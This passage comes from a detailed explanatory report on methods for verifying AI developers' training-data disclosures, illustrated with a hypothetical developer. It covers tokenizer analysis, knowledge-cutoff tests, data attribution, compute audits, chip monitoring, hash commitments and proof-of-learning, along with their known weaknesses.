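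Before training, a developer builds a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Nearly all language models use a method called byte-pair encoding:

1. The program splits a sample of text into single characters (strictly, bytes).
2. It counts every pair of neighbours and joins the most frequent pair into a new token.
3. It applies this merge to the whole sample, counts again, and repeats until the vocabulary is large enough, often at 100,000 tokens or more.

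The result is an ordered list of merges. Many companies publish it even when they keep the weights secret, because customers pay by the token and want to estimate their bills. Each merge joins the pair that was most frequent at that step, so the order depends on the text in the sample. In the list for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, a pair that is common in computer code and rare in prose.

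Suppose a sample contains only English prose and code, and an outsider wants to know the share of code, *α*. She counts pairs in some prose and code of her own, per 1,000 characters:

| Pair | In prose | In code |
|---|---|---|
| space + space | 0 | 45 |
| h + e | 30 | 5 |
| double space + double space | 0 | 20 |
| a + n | 20 | 4 |

The tokenizer's list has these four merges in the same order as the table. Each position gives her an inequality:

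- The double space came before "he", so 45*α* ≥ 30(1 − *α*) + 5*α*, and *α* is at least 43 per cent.
- "He" came before the four spaces, so 30(1 − *α*) + 5*α* ≥ 20*α*, and *α* is at most 67 per cent.
- The four spaces came before "an", so 20*α* ≥ 20(1 − *α*) + 4*α*, and *α* is at least 56 per cent.

Four merges have narrowed the share of code to between 56 and 67 per cent. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the same method with up to 30,000 merges. Each merged pair had to be more common than every competing pair, and each of these comparisons gives an inequality. Some of the inequalities conflict because an outsider's samples never match the developer's text exactly. The paper's program therefore looks for the shares that violate them least.

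The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures. With five languages in the mixture, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points per language, against 20 points for random guessing. With five sources of English text (web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code), the error was larger, at about 1.3 points, because books and web pages share most of their vocabulary. The samples also have to resemble the developer's text. In a test with ten languages, the error rose from 0.015 to 1.7 points when the researchers counted pairs in Wikipedia articles but had built the tokenizers from general web text.

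### Why the tokenizer's text may not be the model's

Hayase and colleagues then applied the method to commercial tokenizers. They estimated that the training sample was 99 per cent English for GPT-2's tokenizer, 63 per cent code for GPT-3.5's and 39 per cent non-English for GPT-4o's. The GPT-2 estimate fits what OpenAI had published.

Meta reported that the training data for its first LLaMA model was 4.5 per cent books and about 82 per cent web pages, but the researchers estimated 23.1 per cent books and 11.3 per cent web pages. They suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different mix, consisting mainly of books. The method may also overestimate books, since it found between 7 and 26 per cent in every tokenizer they studied, including 15 per cent in GPT-2's, for which OpenAI had not deliberately collected any books. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right, so even a fivefold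 discrepancy doesn't refute Meta's figure.

Developers also reuse tokenizers. Meta built Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's 100,000 merges and 27,744 of its own. According to the estimate, the text behind the added merges was 48.5 per cent non-English and 30.2 per cent code. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report, says the model's training data was 8 per cent multilingual text and 17 per cent code. Meta apparently chose the extra merges to fill gaps in OpenAI's vocabulary, and an outsider who analysed the whole list would mostly be measuring OpenAI's data. A tokenizer also cannot reveal post-training data that the developer collected after building it.

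The method is most useful for checking which languages are in the training data. If a developer built its own tokenizer and described its data as almost entirely English, an estimate of 39 per cent non-English text would be strong evidence against the description. The method is much weaker at identifying types of English text. Fennick's hidden books make up 1.25 per cent of the tokens, which is about the size of the method's error under laboratory conditions. It also couldn't distinguish pirated novels from licensed ones.

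### Looking for one dataset in the vocabulary

A researcher who has downloaded the pirated collection can look for evidence that Fennick built its tokenizer partly from it. Rare strings are the useful evidence because they become tokens only if some source repeats them often enough, while common words become tokens whatever the sample contains. OpenAI's tokenizers, for example, contain the token "davidjl", which comes from a Reddit user's data.

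Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, tested whether a tokenizer had been trained on a particular dataset. They trained many tokenizers of their own, some with the dataset and some without, noted which tokens tended to appear only when it was included, and looked for those tokens in the target tokenizer. The AUC was 0.771 against a tokenizer with 200,000 tokens. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, measured how much of the dataset consists of rare tokens from the target's vocabulary. This gave a higher AUC with at most 20 comparison tokenizers instead of 96, but it did not always detect more datasets at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

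These tests partly avoid Zhang and colleagues' objection that nobody can afford to retrain a commercial model without the disputed text. Hayase and colleagues trained a tokenizer on 10 gigabytes of text in about ten minutes. But the outsider still has to guess what the rest of the developer's sample looked like, and a wrong guess affects the error rate.

Suppose a piracy group put its name at the top of 200,000 files in Fennick's collection. If that name were a token in Fennick's vocabulary and rarely occurred elsewhere on the web, the researcher would have good evidence against the claim "We excluded known collections of pirated books". She would find nothing if Fennick's filters had removed the line containing the name, or if Fennick had used another company's tokenizer.

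### Estimating the mix from the model's own writing

When a model receives a prompt that suggests no topic, it tends to write the kinds of text it saw most often in training. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports rough estimates of the training mix of two small models, based on text they generated from a random starting token. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) extended this idea in *LLMSurgeon* by training a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and correcting its counts for how often it confused each category with the others.

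For example, suppose a classifier labels 80 per cent of book passages as books, but also 10 per cent of web pages. It labels 17 per cent of a model's output as books. If *π* is the true share of books in the output, then

0.8*π* + 0.1(1 − *π*) = 0.17,

so *π* is 10 per cent.

The researchers tested the method on models whose developers had published the mix. They measured the overlap between the true and estimated mixes, where 100 per cent means the two are identical. With six broad categories, the overlap was 94 per cent for OLMo 1B and 95 per cent for LLaMA 7B, but 79 per cent for another open model, Amber. With 17 categories, the overlap fell to between 62 and 66 per cent.

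A high overlap can hide large errors in the smaller categories. These are the figures for OLMo 3, where the overlap was 86 per cent:

| Category | Actual share | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.9% | 75.4% |
| Books | 12.6% | 3.4% |
| Code | 7.1% | 12.4% |
| StackExchange | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Scientific papers | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Wikipedia | 0.04% | 8.3% |

If the Allen Institute had falsely declared that 3.4 per cent of its data was books, this test would have supported the declaration.

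Luo and colleagues did better with text that differs sharply from the rest. When they replaced 5, 10 or 20 per cent of a small model's training data with toxic text, they estimated 7.9, 12.0 and 22.7 per cent. But the method can't separate sources that read alike. When they treated Common Crawl and C4, a cleaned-up part of Common Crawl, as two categories, the overlap for LLaMA 7B dropped from 95 to 42 per cent. The method also can't find a category the outsider didn't think of, and post-training may change what a model writes so much that its output no longer reflects the original mix.

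The method might therefore reveal that the "types of content" field omits a category making up a fifth of a developer's data. An omission of one or two per cent would be too small to distinguish from the method's errors. Most outsiders could also query only Fennick's post-trained chatbot.

### Testing the declared collection date

The latest collection date is one of the most precise answers on the form because the developer has to give a month and year. If a model without web access can reliably name the winner of an unpredictable election held in June, its developer must have collected data after March.

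Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, looked for the date to which a model's knowledge corresponds:

1. They collected 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and saved each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. They computed the model's loss on the first 512 tokens of every version, and converted it to "perplexity", which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss.
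3. They averaged the results for each month, leaving out the most extreme values.
4. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia.

Three models trained only on the Pile, a public dataset with a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, had their minimum in March 2020. RedPajama's minimum was in mid-2019, even though its developers had included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

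The researchers searched the training data to find out why. More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's data were older versions, most of which came from Common Crawl. A web archive from 2023 contains many pages that nobody has updated for years, and duplicate filters often miss copies that differ slightly. The researchers could find this out only because the data was public. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) makes the same point about OLMo, whose users can check which version of a document went into training.

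Excluding a site from training data does not always exclude its content. FalconRW's developers removed every page from wikipedia.org, but the model still fitted versions of Wikipedia articles from around January 2020 better than earlier or later ones, because other websites had copied the articles.

Outsiders without token probabilities can ask questions instead. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, wrote 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have answered in advance, about seven per week. They graded each model's answers and used a statistical procedure to find the dates at which the grades dropped. Here are some of the results:

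| Model | Developer's date | Grades dropped in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | mid-2024 | September 2023 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |

A drop before the declared date does not show that the developer lied. People keep writing about an event for years, so a model sees far less text about the last few months before its cutoff than about earlier ones. *LibEvoBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in programming, where models did worse on newer versions of software libraries, even those released before the cutoff. It attributes this to programmers not yet having written much code with them. Some late data may also be used only in post-training.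 For example, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has pre-training data up to September 2025 and post-training data up to May 2026, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026).

A model's apparent cutoff also depends on the topic tested. Pęzik and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B's knowledge of the news dropped off in September 2023, shortly before Meta's stated cutoff of December 2023. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tested the same model on financial facts and found that it did no better than chance on those from after the second quarter of 2021.

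A drop after the declared date casts more doubt on the disclosure. GPT-3.5 Turbo's second drop suggests that OpenAI used some material from after September 2021, although guesses and grading errors could also have produced it. Vague wording can make a disclosure harder to contradict here too. *Re-Search* (2026) cites an audit that puts the effective cutoff of DeepSeek-V4-Flash at July 2025. DeepSeek's summary gives a date of about May 2025, but for only "some" of the data, so the two don't conflict.

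A model's own report of its training cutoff can be wrong. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b gave its cutoff as September 2021, two years before its knowledge dropped off.

These tests can therefore catch a developer that claims to have stopped collecting data much earlier than it did. If a newspaper opted out in January 2026 and Fennick claims to have stopped collecting in December 2025, correct answers about news from February would refute the claim. The tests would probably miss a few weeks of extra collection, and sometimes several months. *FinCutBench* (2026) measured the end of Claude Haiku 4.5's financial knowledge at February 2025. That matches Anthropic's date for reliable knowledge, but the model's training data runs to July. If Anthropic had declared February as its latest collection date, the test would not have exposed the error.

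Publication dates could give a hint about Fennick's books. An outsider with token probabilities could calculate the average loss on several hundred novels published each month. If the loss rose abruptly for novels published after October 2023, and the pirated collection also ended that month, the coincidence would be suspicious, but it would not prove much because another source of novels may have ended at the same time.

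### Tracing an output back to training data

Data attribution estimates how much particular training items contributed to a model's output. The obvious way to find out is to remove an item, train the model again and see what changes, but nobody can afford this for a large model. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. If *z* is a training item and *q* is the output in question, then

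change in the loss on *q* if the developer had left out *z* ≈ (1/*n*) · g_q · H⁻¹ · g_z

where *n* is the number of training items. The first section used g for the slopes that show how the loss changes as each weight increases. Here g_z contains the slopes for the training item and g_q those for the output. H, the Hessian, describes how quickly the slopes themselves change as the weights move. Multiplying g_z by the inverse of H gives the direction in which the weights would have moved without *z*, and multiplying by g_q shows what that movement would have done to the loss on *q*. A large positive result means that the output would have been less probable without the item.

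Suppose a toy model has one weight and 100 training items, with g_q = 0.6, g_z = 0.5 and H = 2. Leaving out *z* would then raise the loss on *q* by about 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 2 ÷ 100 = 0.0015.

H is far too large to compute for a real model, since a model with 8 billion weights gives it 64 billion billion entries. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) sorts the methods that need less computation into several groups. Some replace H with a simplified version, while others add up an item's effects at several checkpoints. TRAK (2023) uses random projection to compress each item's slopes into a much shorter list of numbers, then does the calculation on these lists. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, instead adjust the model slightly towards and away from the output, then check which training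 items' losses change most.

Text search is an even simpler method. BM25, a standard search engine formula, ranks documents by the words they share with the model's output, giving rare words more weight. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute released in 2025, takes seconds to find word-for-word matches between a model's output and its entire training data of several trillion tokens. A match shows that the training data contains the phrase, but not that the model learned it from that document.

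### How accurate attribution is

Researchers don't agree on whether gradient-based attribution methods, which require a lot of computation, beat plain text search. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* describes the evidence as conflicting, because the text search method BM25 does better than gradient-based methods in some comparisons and worse in others. The usual test is to retrain a model on random subsets of its data and check whether the attribution scores predicted how the model changed. But two training runs on identical data give somewhat different models, so a method can fail the test because of noise. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a method finds the right documents either.

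*Under the Influence* (2026) raises the more basic objection that earlier evaluations on pre-training data did not check whether the highest-scoring items had anything to do with the behaviour in question. An item may score high because it shares some other feature with the output. If Fennick's model writes a gloomy detective story, for instance, the top item could be a newspaper report with similar vocabulary.

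Training on a single book also has only a tiny effect. Banaei and colleagues found that one exposure to a document barely lowers the model's loss on it. The effect on other text is normally even smaller and easily lost in the noise between training runs.

### Why attribution can't find a missing source

Computing g_z in the formula requires the text of *z*, so attribution ranks only the items that the checker supplies. If Fennick gave an auditor the weights and all of its data except the pirated books, every method would still produce a ranking, perhaps with reviews and fan pages at the top, but the ranking wouldn't show that a million novels were missing.

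The formula also doesn't depend on whether the developer trained on *z*. An auditor could compute a score for a novel published after the model was trained, and the score might be high if the novel resembled the output. A novelist with the weights and her own book therefore can't use a high score to prove that Fennick trained on the book.

An auditor who has the dataset can learn more by searching its text. Suppose a publisher gets Fennick's model to reproduce long passages from throughout a bestseller, but the auditor searches the data that Fennick handed over and finds only the few sentences that reviewers quoted. Fennick must then have trained on some text that it did not hand over, or on an altered copy. Text search could reveal a much smaller omission than any estimate of the mix, even a single book, but only if the model has memorised the missing text.

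If Fennick handed over everything, the auditor would see the pirated books and could count their tokens exactly without attribution. Attribution is more relevant to the second item in California's list, how the datasets further the system's intended purpose. If Fennick wrote that its smaller datasets served only to improve factual answers, an auditor could test whether the novels had a stronger influence on the model's fiction. But the result might depend on the attribution method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the desired claim. An auditor should choose several methods before seeing any results, and report the results from all of them.

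## Checking the amount of data against the computing power used

None of the tests so far can check the size range that Fennick ticked for text, 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, but the amount of computing power it used might make a check possible. A developer has to do a certain amount of arithmetic for every token it trains on, so an outsider who knows how much arithmetic Fennick did and how many weights its model has can estimate how many tokens it processed.

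### Six operations per weight per token

The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *C* is the number of operations (single additions or multiplications), *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens the model processes during training. The 6 comes from counting the work for one weight and one token:

1. To predict the next token, the program multiplies the weight by an input and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations.
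2. Training also needs the weight's slope. If the weight *w* turns an input *x* into *y* = *wx*, its slope is the slope at *y* times *x*. The program multiplies these and adds the result to the batch's total, which takes two more operations.
3. The weights in earlier layers need slopes too. To reach them, the program has to work out the slope at *x*, which is the slope at *y* times *w*. Another multiplication and addition bring the count to six.

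*LLMCarbon* (2023), a method for estimating the carbon footprint of language models, uses 6 floating-point operations per parameter per token for training and 2 for running a model, which needs only the forward pass. Updating the weights adds almost no computation because it happens once per batch, and a batch can contain millions of tokens.

If Fennick's model has 100 billion weights, training it on 8 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

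### Llama 3.1 405B as an example

Meta published all three numbers for its largest model of 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 405 billion weights, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵.

The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Meta may have used the same formula to calculate its total. The number and speed of the chips provide a more independent check. Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, each doing about 400 trillion useful operations per second. At that rate the run would take about 67 days. Meta kept the chips training more than 90 per cent of the time, so interruptions would extend the run to 75 days at most. Meta's statistics on breakdowns cover a 54-day stretch of the run, so a total of 67 to 75 days is plausible.

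The training schedule also fits. Meta planned the run for 1.2 million steps, with batches of 4 million tokens at first and 16 million later. At those batch sizes, 15.6 trillion tokens would take about 1.15 million steps. A log of steps and batch sizes would be more useful to an auditor than any estimate based on chips, because multiplying the number of steps by the batch size gives the number of tokens directly.

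An outsider would seldom know how fast the chips ran. The 400 trillion operations per second were 41 per cent of the H100's theoretical speed. Someone who knew Meta's chip count and dates but assumed full speed would have estimated about 38 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion.

The number of weights matters just as much. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the formula to a range of open models. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion weights, processed 36 trillion tokens in training, more than twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, with less than a twentieth of the operations. Outsiders can therefore infer little about the amount of data from total computing power unless the developer also discloses the model's size, which most developers of closed models don't do.

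### What breaks the formula

Meta chose a "dense" design, in which every token uses every weight. Many other models are mixtures of experts, whose weights are divided into groups, and each token passes through only a few groups. For these models, *N* has to be the number of weights each token uses. If a model has eight times as many weights as each token uses, an outsider who puts the total into the formula will get an eighth of the true number of tokens.

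Repeated passes over the data cause an error in the other direction. The formula counts tokens processed, whereas developers report the size of the data on the EU form. Training twice on 5 trillion tokens takes as much computing as training once on 10 trillion, so outsiders can't tell from the amount of computing which of the two a developer did.

Generating synthetic data uses computing power before training starts. If Fennick used a model with 400 billion active weights to generate 1 trillion tokens, this would take 2 × 400 billion × 1 trillion, or 8 × 10²³ operations. An auditor who mistook those operations for training would overestimate Fennick's training data by 1.3 trillion tokens. Any text that Fennick generated and then discarded would inflate the estimate further.

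The largest distortion probably comes from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts problems and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Suppose Fennick's model makes 500 attempts at each of a million mathematics problems and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, or 5 trillion tokens in all. Writing each token takes two operations per weight and training on it takes six, so the total is 4 × 10²⁴ operations. This would nearly double Fennick's computing, even though the problems themselves might contain only 200 million tokens.

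Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies* reports that the computing power for this kind of training had grown roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. The research group expected that this kind of training could soon use most of the total computing power. The models' abilities don't reveal how that total is split either. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index.

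Developers also use a lot of computing power on runs that never become a product. Before training Llama 3, Meta trained several small models on each candidate mix of data to predict how a large model trained on that mix would perform. To judge a small dataset, it took a half-trained model with 8 billion weights and trained it on 40 billion more tokens, 30 per cent of them from the new dataset. By the formula, each of these tests took about 2 × 10²¹ operations. That is tiny, but developers run many experiments, and some are much larger.

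### How far outside estimates can be off

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that laboratories usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

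One estimator has already shown what the correction does to his figures. Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of training runs on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he worked out what else would have to change if the true figure was about a quarter of that:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
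|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3 × 10²⁶ | about 7 × 10²⁵ |
| Active weights | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active weight | 120 | 60 |
| Tokens implied by these figures | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |

The implied amount of data fell by 51 trillion tokens, more than six times everything Fennick trained on. The new estimates are still guesses, because Anthropic did not say which models were below 10²⁶ operations. Nesov also dropped his assumption that Anthropic trained with 8-bit numbers. Chips process these faster than 16-bit numbers, so under that assumption even a correct count of chips and days would have given him the wrong number of operations.

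Anthropic had corrected outsiders before. In March 2025, Willison (2025) posted a note on his blog in which a writer said that, after they published an article, Anthropic told them Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-class model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Both corrections went in the same direction, which suggests that outsiders' errors may not average out.

Estimates for a whole company have different problems. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* bases its estimates for OpenAI on the company's own disclosures of its electrical capacity, which were 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch believes these figures refer to the peak power draw of the computing equipment, but isn't sure whether they include the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models.

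An outsider who sees only a company's total spending on computing could also miss the entire training of a large model. Epoch's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours at the speed of Meta's chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million, or 1.4 per cent of that quarter's spending.

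### What a compute audit would involve

An auditor with access to the developer or its suppliers could do better. She would need to know how many chips the developer owned or rented and what each one did during every hour of the period. Some of this information is already in ordinary business records, such as cloud companies' hourly bills. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one advantage of regulating computing power is that outside parties such as cloud providers can check its use without revealing the developer's proprietary details.

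Electricity meters provide cruder evidence. Large training runs draw high power for long periods, and the load on Meta's data centre could change by tens of megawatts when all its chips paused together to save a checkpoint. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of monitoring methods, power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulations, financial modelling or other heavy computing.

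The most complete plan for a log on the chip itself is from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. He designed it to let governments enforce rules on very large training runs, and it works as follows:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is holding, and stores a short fingerprint of the copy.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript of each run, with the data, settings and checkpoints.
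3. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, check that nobody has tampered with them, and read the fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer has to produce a training transcript that leads to those weights. How an inspector can confirm this by re-running parts of the training is the subject of the next section.

Copying the weights at random times stops a developer from loading harmless ones just before a scheduled copy. Registers of who has bought which chips would stop it from training on chips that the inspectors don't know about.

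Inspectors may need to check only a small sample of chips. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips and secretly uses 2,000 of them for 30 days, and each chip saves a copy every ten days on average. Each of those 2,000 chips has a 95 per cent chance of having saved at least one copy in that time, so a chip chosen at random from all 20,000 has a 9.5 per cent chance of exposing the run. If inspectors check *s* chips, the chance of missing the run is 0.905^*s*, which falls below 10 per cent at 24 chips. Shavit estimated that monitoring 10 million chips worldwide for runs of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

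It remains a proposal. Many chips companies have already bought lack the necessary security features, and the chip's software would have to locate a program's weights in memory. A run as small as Fennick's, with half of 10²⁵ operations, would also need about twice as many inspections.

Researchers have tested ways to recognise training from outside the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that software can classify workloads well in clouds whose customers cooperate, but finds no systematic tests against customers who disguise their work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, describes two 2026 experiments that included such disguises. The classifiers were 97 and 98 per cent accurate overall, but they detected as little as 43 per cent of the training under some disguises they had not seen before.

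Kimpson instead clamped a current sensor to the power cable of a single H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip did only what its operator had declared, which was answering queries or sitting idle. Software that learned only from these recordings then flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among queries, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But an operator could cheat by training during the initial recordings. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold was enough to make one kind of hidden training undetectable. The model in the experiment was also very small, at 168 million weights, and nobody has shown that the method works for thousands of chips training together.

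Because each method has gaps, recent proposals combine several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification, including logging on the chips, taps on the network between them, current sensors, partial re-running of declared work, and protection for whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a register of workloads, so that an operator can account for enough of its chip-hours to rule out a large secret run. It also suggests splitting chips into small groups, with connections between groups too slow for joint training.

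The proposal closest to an ordinary audit is in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026). Each company would keep a database of all its chip-hours that lists each research job's owner, time window, code and datasets. The company would publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor would check it. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is too easy to cheat, but that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

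Parts of this kind of checking have begun. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how the company divides its computing power and described a plan to let outside evaluators monitor such measurements from inside the company. The evaluators would examine the pace of AI development, and the plan does not include checking training-data summaries.

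### What an audit would find at Fennick

The 100 billion tokens of hidden books account for 1.25 per cent of the operations in Fennick's pre-training run. On a cluster like Meta's, the run would take about eight and a half days, including about two and a half hours for the books. Meta noticed that its chips slowed by 1 to 2 per cent at midday because of the heat, and a slowdown of that size could hide the time spent on the books. A 6 per cent error in an audit would amount to 480 billion tokens, nearly five times as many as the books contain.

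A false answer about training on users' chats could be even harder to catch. If Fennick fine-tuned its model in three passes over a billion tokens of chats, this would add less than 0.04 per cent to the computing power used.

The auditor might detect a larger lie. Suppose Fennick had trained on 30 trillion tokens and ticked the middle band anyway. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and the auditor would find 1.8 × 10²⁵. That threefold gap is too big for measurement error, although Fennick could say that it trained on the same 10 trillion tokens three times or used the extra operations for reinforcement learning. The auditor would then ask for the log of training steps and the dataset files to check that explanation. She might also find a month of training that belongs to no declared model, and Fennick would have to account for the data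 used in it.

The opposite mismatch is harder to explain. If a developer ticked the top band, over 10 trillion tokens, but used only enough computing power to train on 3 trillion, it can't have trained on the amount it declared. But a developer that wants to hide its sources has little reason to exaggerate how much data it used.

Even a perfectly accurate audit would not reveal the books, because the band that Fennick ticked is correct with or without them. The formula also doesn't take into account what the tokens say, so training on a page of a pirated novel takes as much computing power as training on a page of Jane Austen. Dean and Larsen's database would help the auditor a little more, since it lists the datasets for each job. One entry in their example is "web-mix-v9". If Fennick's log had an entry like that, the auditor would have to open the dataset to see whether it contained a million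 novels, and she would also need evidence that Fennick really trained on it.

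## Committing to a dataset in advance and re-running parts of the training

A dataset without pirated novels would clear Fennick only if Fennick had trained its model on that dataset and nothing else. A developer can use cryptography to commit to a dataset before training, which takes little computation. Showing that the model was trained on that dataset alone is harder, and researchers have mostly tried to do it by re-running parts of the training.

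### Fixing a dataset with a hash

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Nobody has found two files with the same SHA-256 hash, and the only known way to recover a file from its hash is to guess files and hash each guess until one matches.

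Fennick could hash its whole dataset before training and publish the hash. This would commit Fennick to that dataset, because if it later showed an auditor a version with one novel removed, the hash would be different. But the auditor would need the entire dataset to check the hash. A Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of individual documents in pairs, avoids this problem.

Suppose the dataset has only four documents, A to D, and a toy hash function gives them the numbers 17, 42, 63 and 88. To combine two hashes *x* and *y*, the toy function takes the last two digits of 3*x* + 5*y*:

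1. For A and B, 3 × 17 + 5 × 42 = 261, which gives 61.
2. For C and D, 3 × 63 + 5 × 88 = 629, which gives 29.
3. For these two results, 3 × 61 + 5 × 29 = 328, which gives 28.

Fennick publishes only the last number, 28, known as the root. To show the author of B later that her text is in the set, it sends her B and the numbers 17 and 29. She hashes B and gets 42, combines that with 17 to get 61, and combines 61 with 29 to get 28, which matches the root. She has not seen A, C or D. If Fennick had sent her a document that was not in the set, with the hash 43, her final result would have been 43 instead of 28.

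The proof stays short for large datasets. According to *PrivaDE* (2025), a paper on data marketplaces, the number of extra hashes is the base-2 logarithm of the number of documents, rounded up. If Fennick's dataset had 8 billion documents, Fennick would have to send 33 hashes, or about one kilobyte.

The hashes can still leak information. The number 17 is the hash of A, so an author who suspects that A is a particular novel could hash that novel and check whether the result is 17. *Trust but Verify* (2021), a paper on transport data, therefore adds a random number to each document before hashing it, so that proving one document is in the set reveals nothing about the others.

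### Proving that a document is not there

A novelist would often rather have proof that her book is not in the dataset. *Zk-SNARK for String Match* (2025) notes that ordinary Merkle trees can't directly prove absence. Fennick could prove it by opening every document, but that would reveal the whole dataset.

*Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) describes the usual solution of sorting the records before building the tree. The four toy hashes are already in order. If the novel's hash is 50, Fennick can prove that 42 is in second place and 63 in third, which leaves no room for 50 between them. The novelist also has to know that the whole list is in order, because Fennick could otherwise have put 50 after 88. An auditor with access to all the hashes could confirm the order once for everybody.

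The larger problem is that this proves only that one exact file is absent. If Fennick's copy of the novel lacked the title page or contained a scanning error, it would have a different hash, and the proof would be correct even though the novel was in the dataset. Hashing every short run of tokens instead of whole documents would help, since most runs in a pirated copy match the original. But no choice of unit settles what counts as the same text, and *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that disclosure rules should also consider where data came from and how the developer processed it.

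### Proof-of-learning

The idea of checking a training run by repeating parts of it came from disputes over stolen models. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a way for a company to prove that it had done the work of training a model. During training, the company periodically saves checkpoints and logs the batches, hashes of the data, and the settings. An auditor then loads one checkpoint, trains on the logged batches up to the next, and compares the resulting weights with the company's.

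The two sets of weights almost never match exactly, because computers round after each addition and chips often vary the order of additions for speed, which slightly changes the total. The auditor therefore accepts the segment if the distance between the two sets is below a threshold. To save work, she repeats only the largest updates in each pass through the data, since a faked log is likely to contain large jumps. Jia and colleagues argued that a thief with only the final weights would need at least as much computing to fake a log as to train the model, because training is hard to run backwards.

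Five months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) presented much cheaper fakes. The most practical one works like this:

1. The thief picks some starting weights and draws a straight line from them to the stolen ones.
2. He places fake checkpoints along the line, so close together that each gap is smaller than the auditor's threshold.
3. He alters some training data until training on it hardly moves the weights at all.

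When the auditor re-runs a segment, the model's weights barely change. The next fake checkpoint is also close to the starting weights, so the segment passes.

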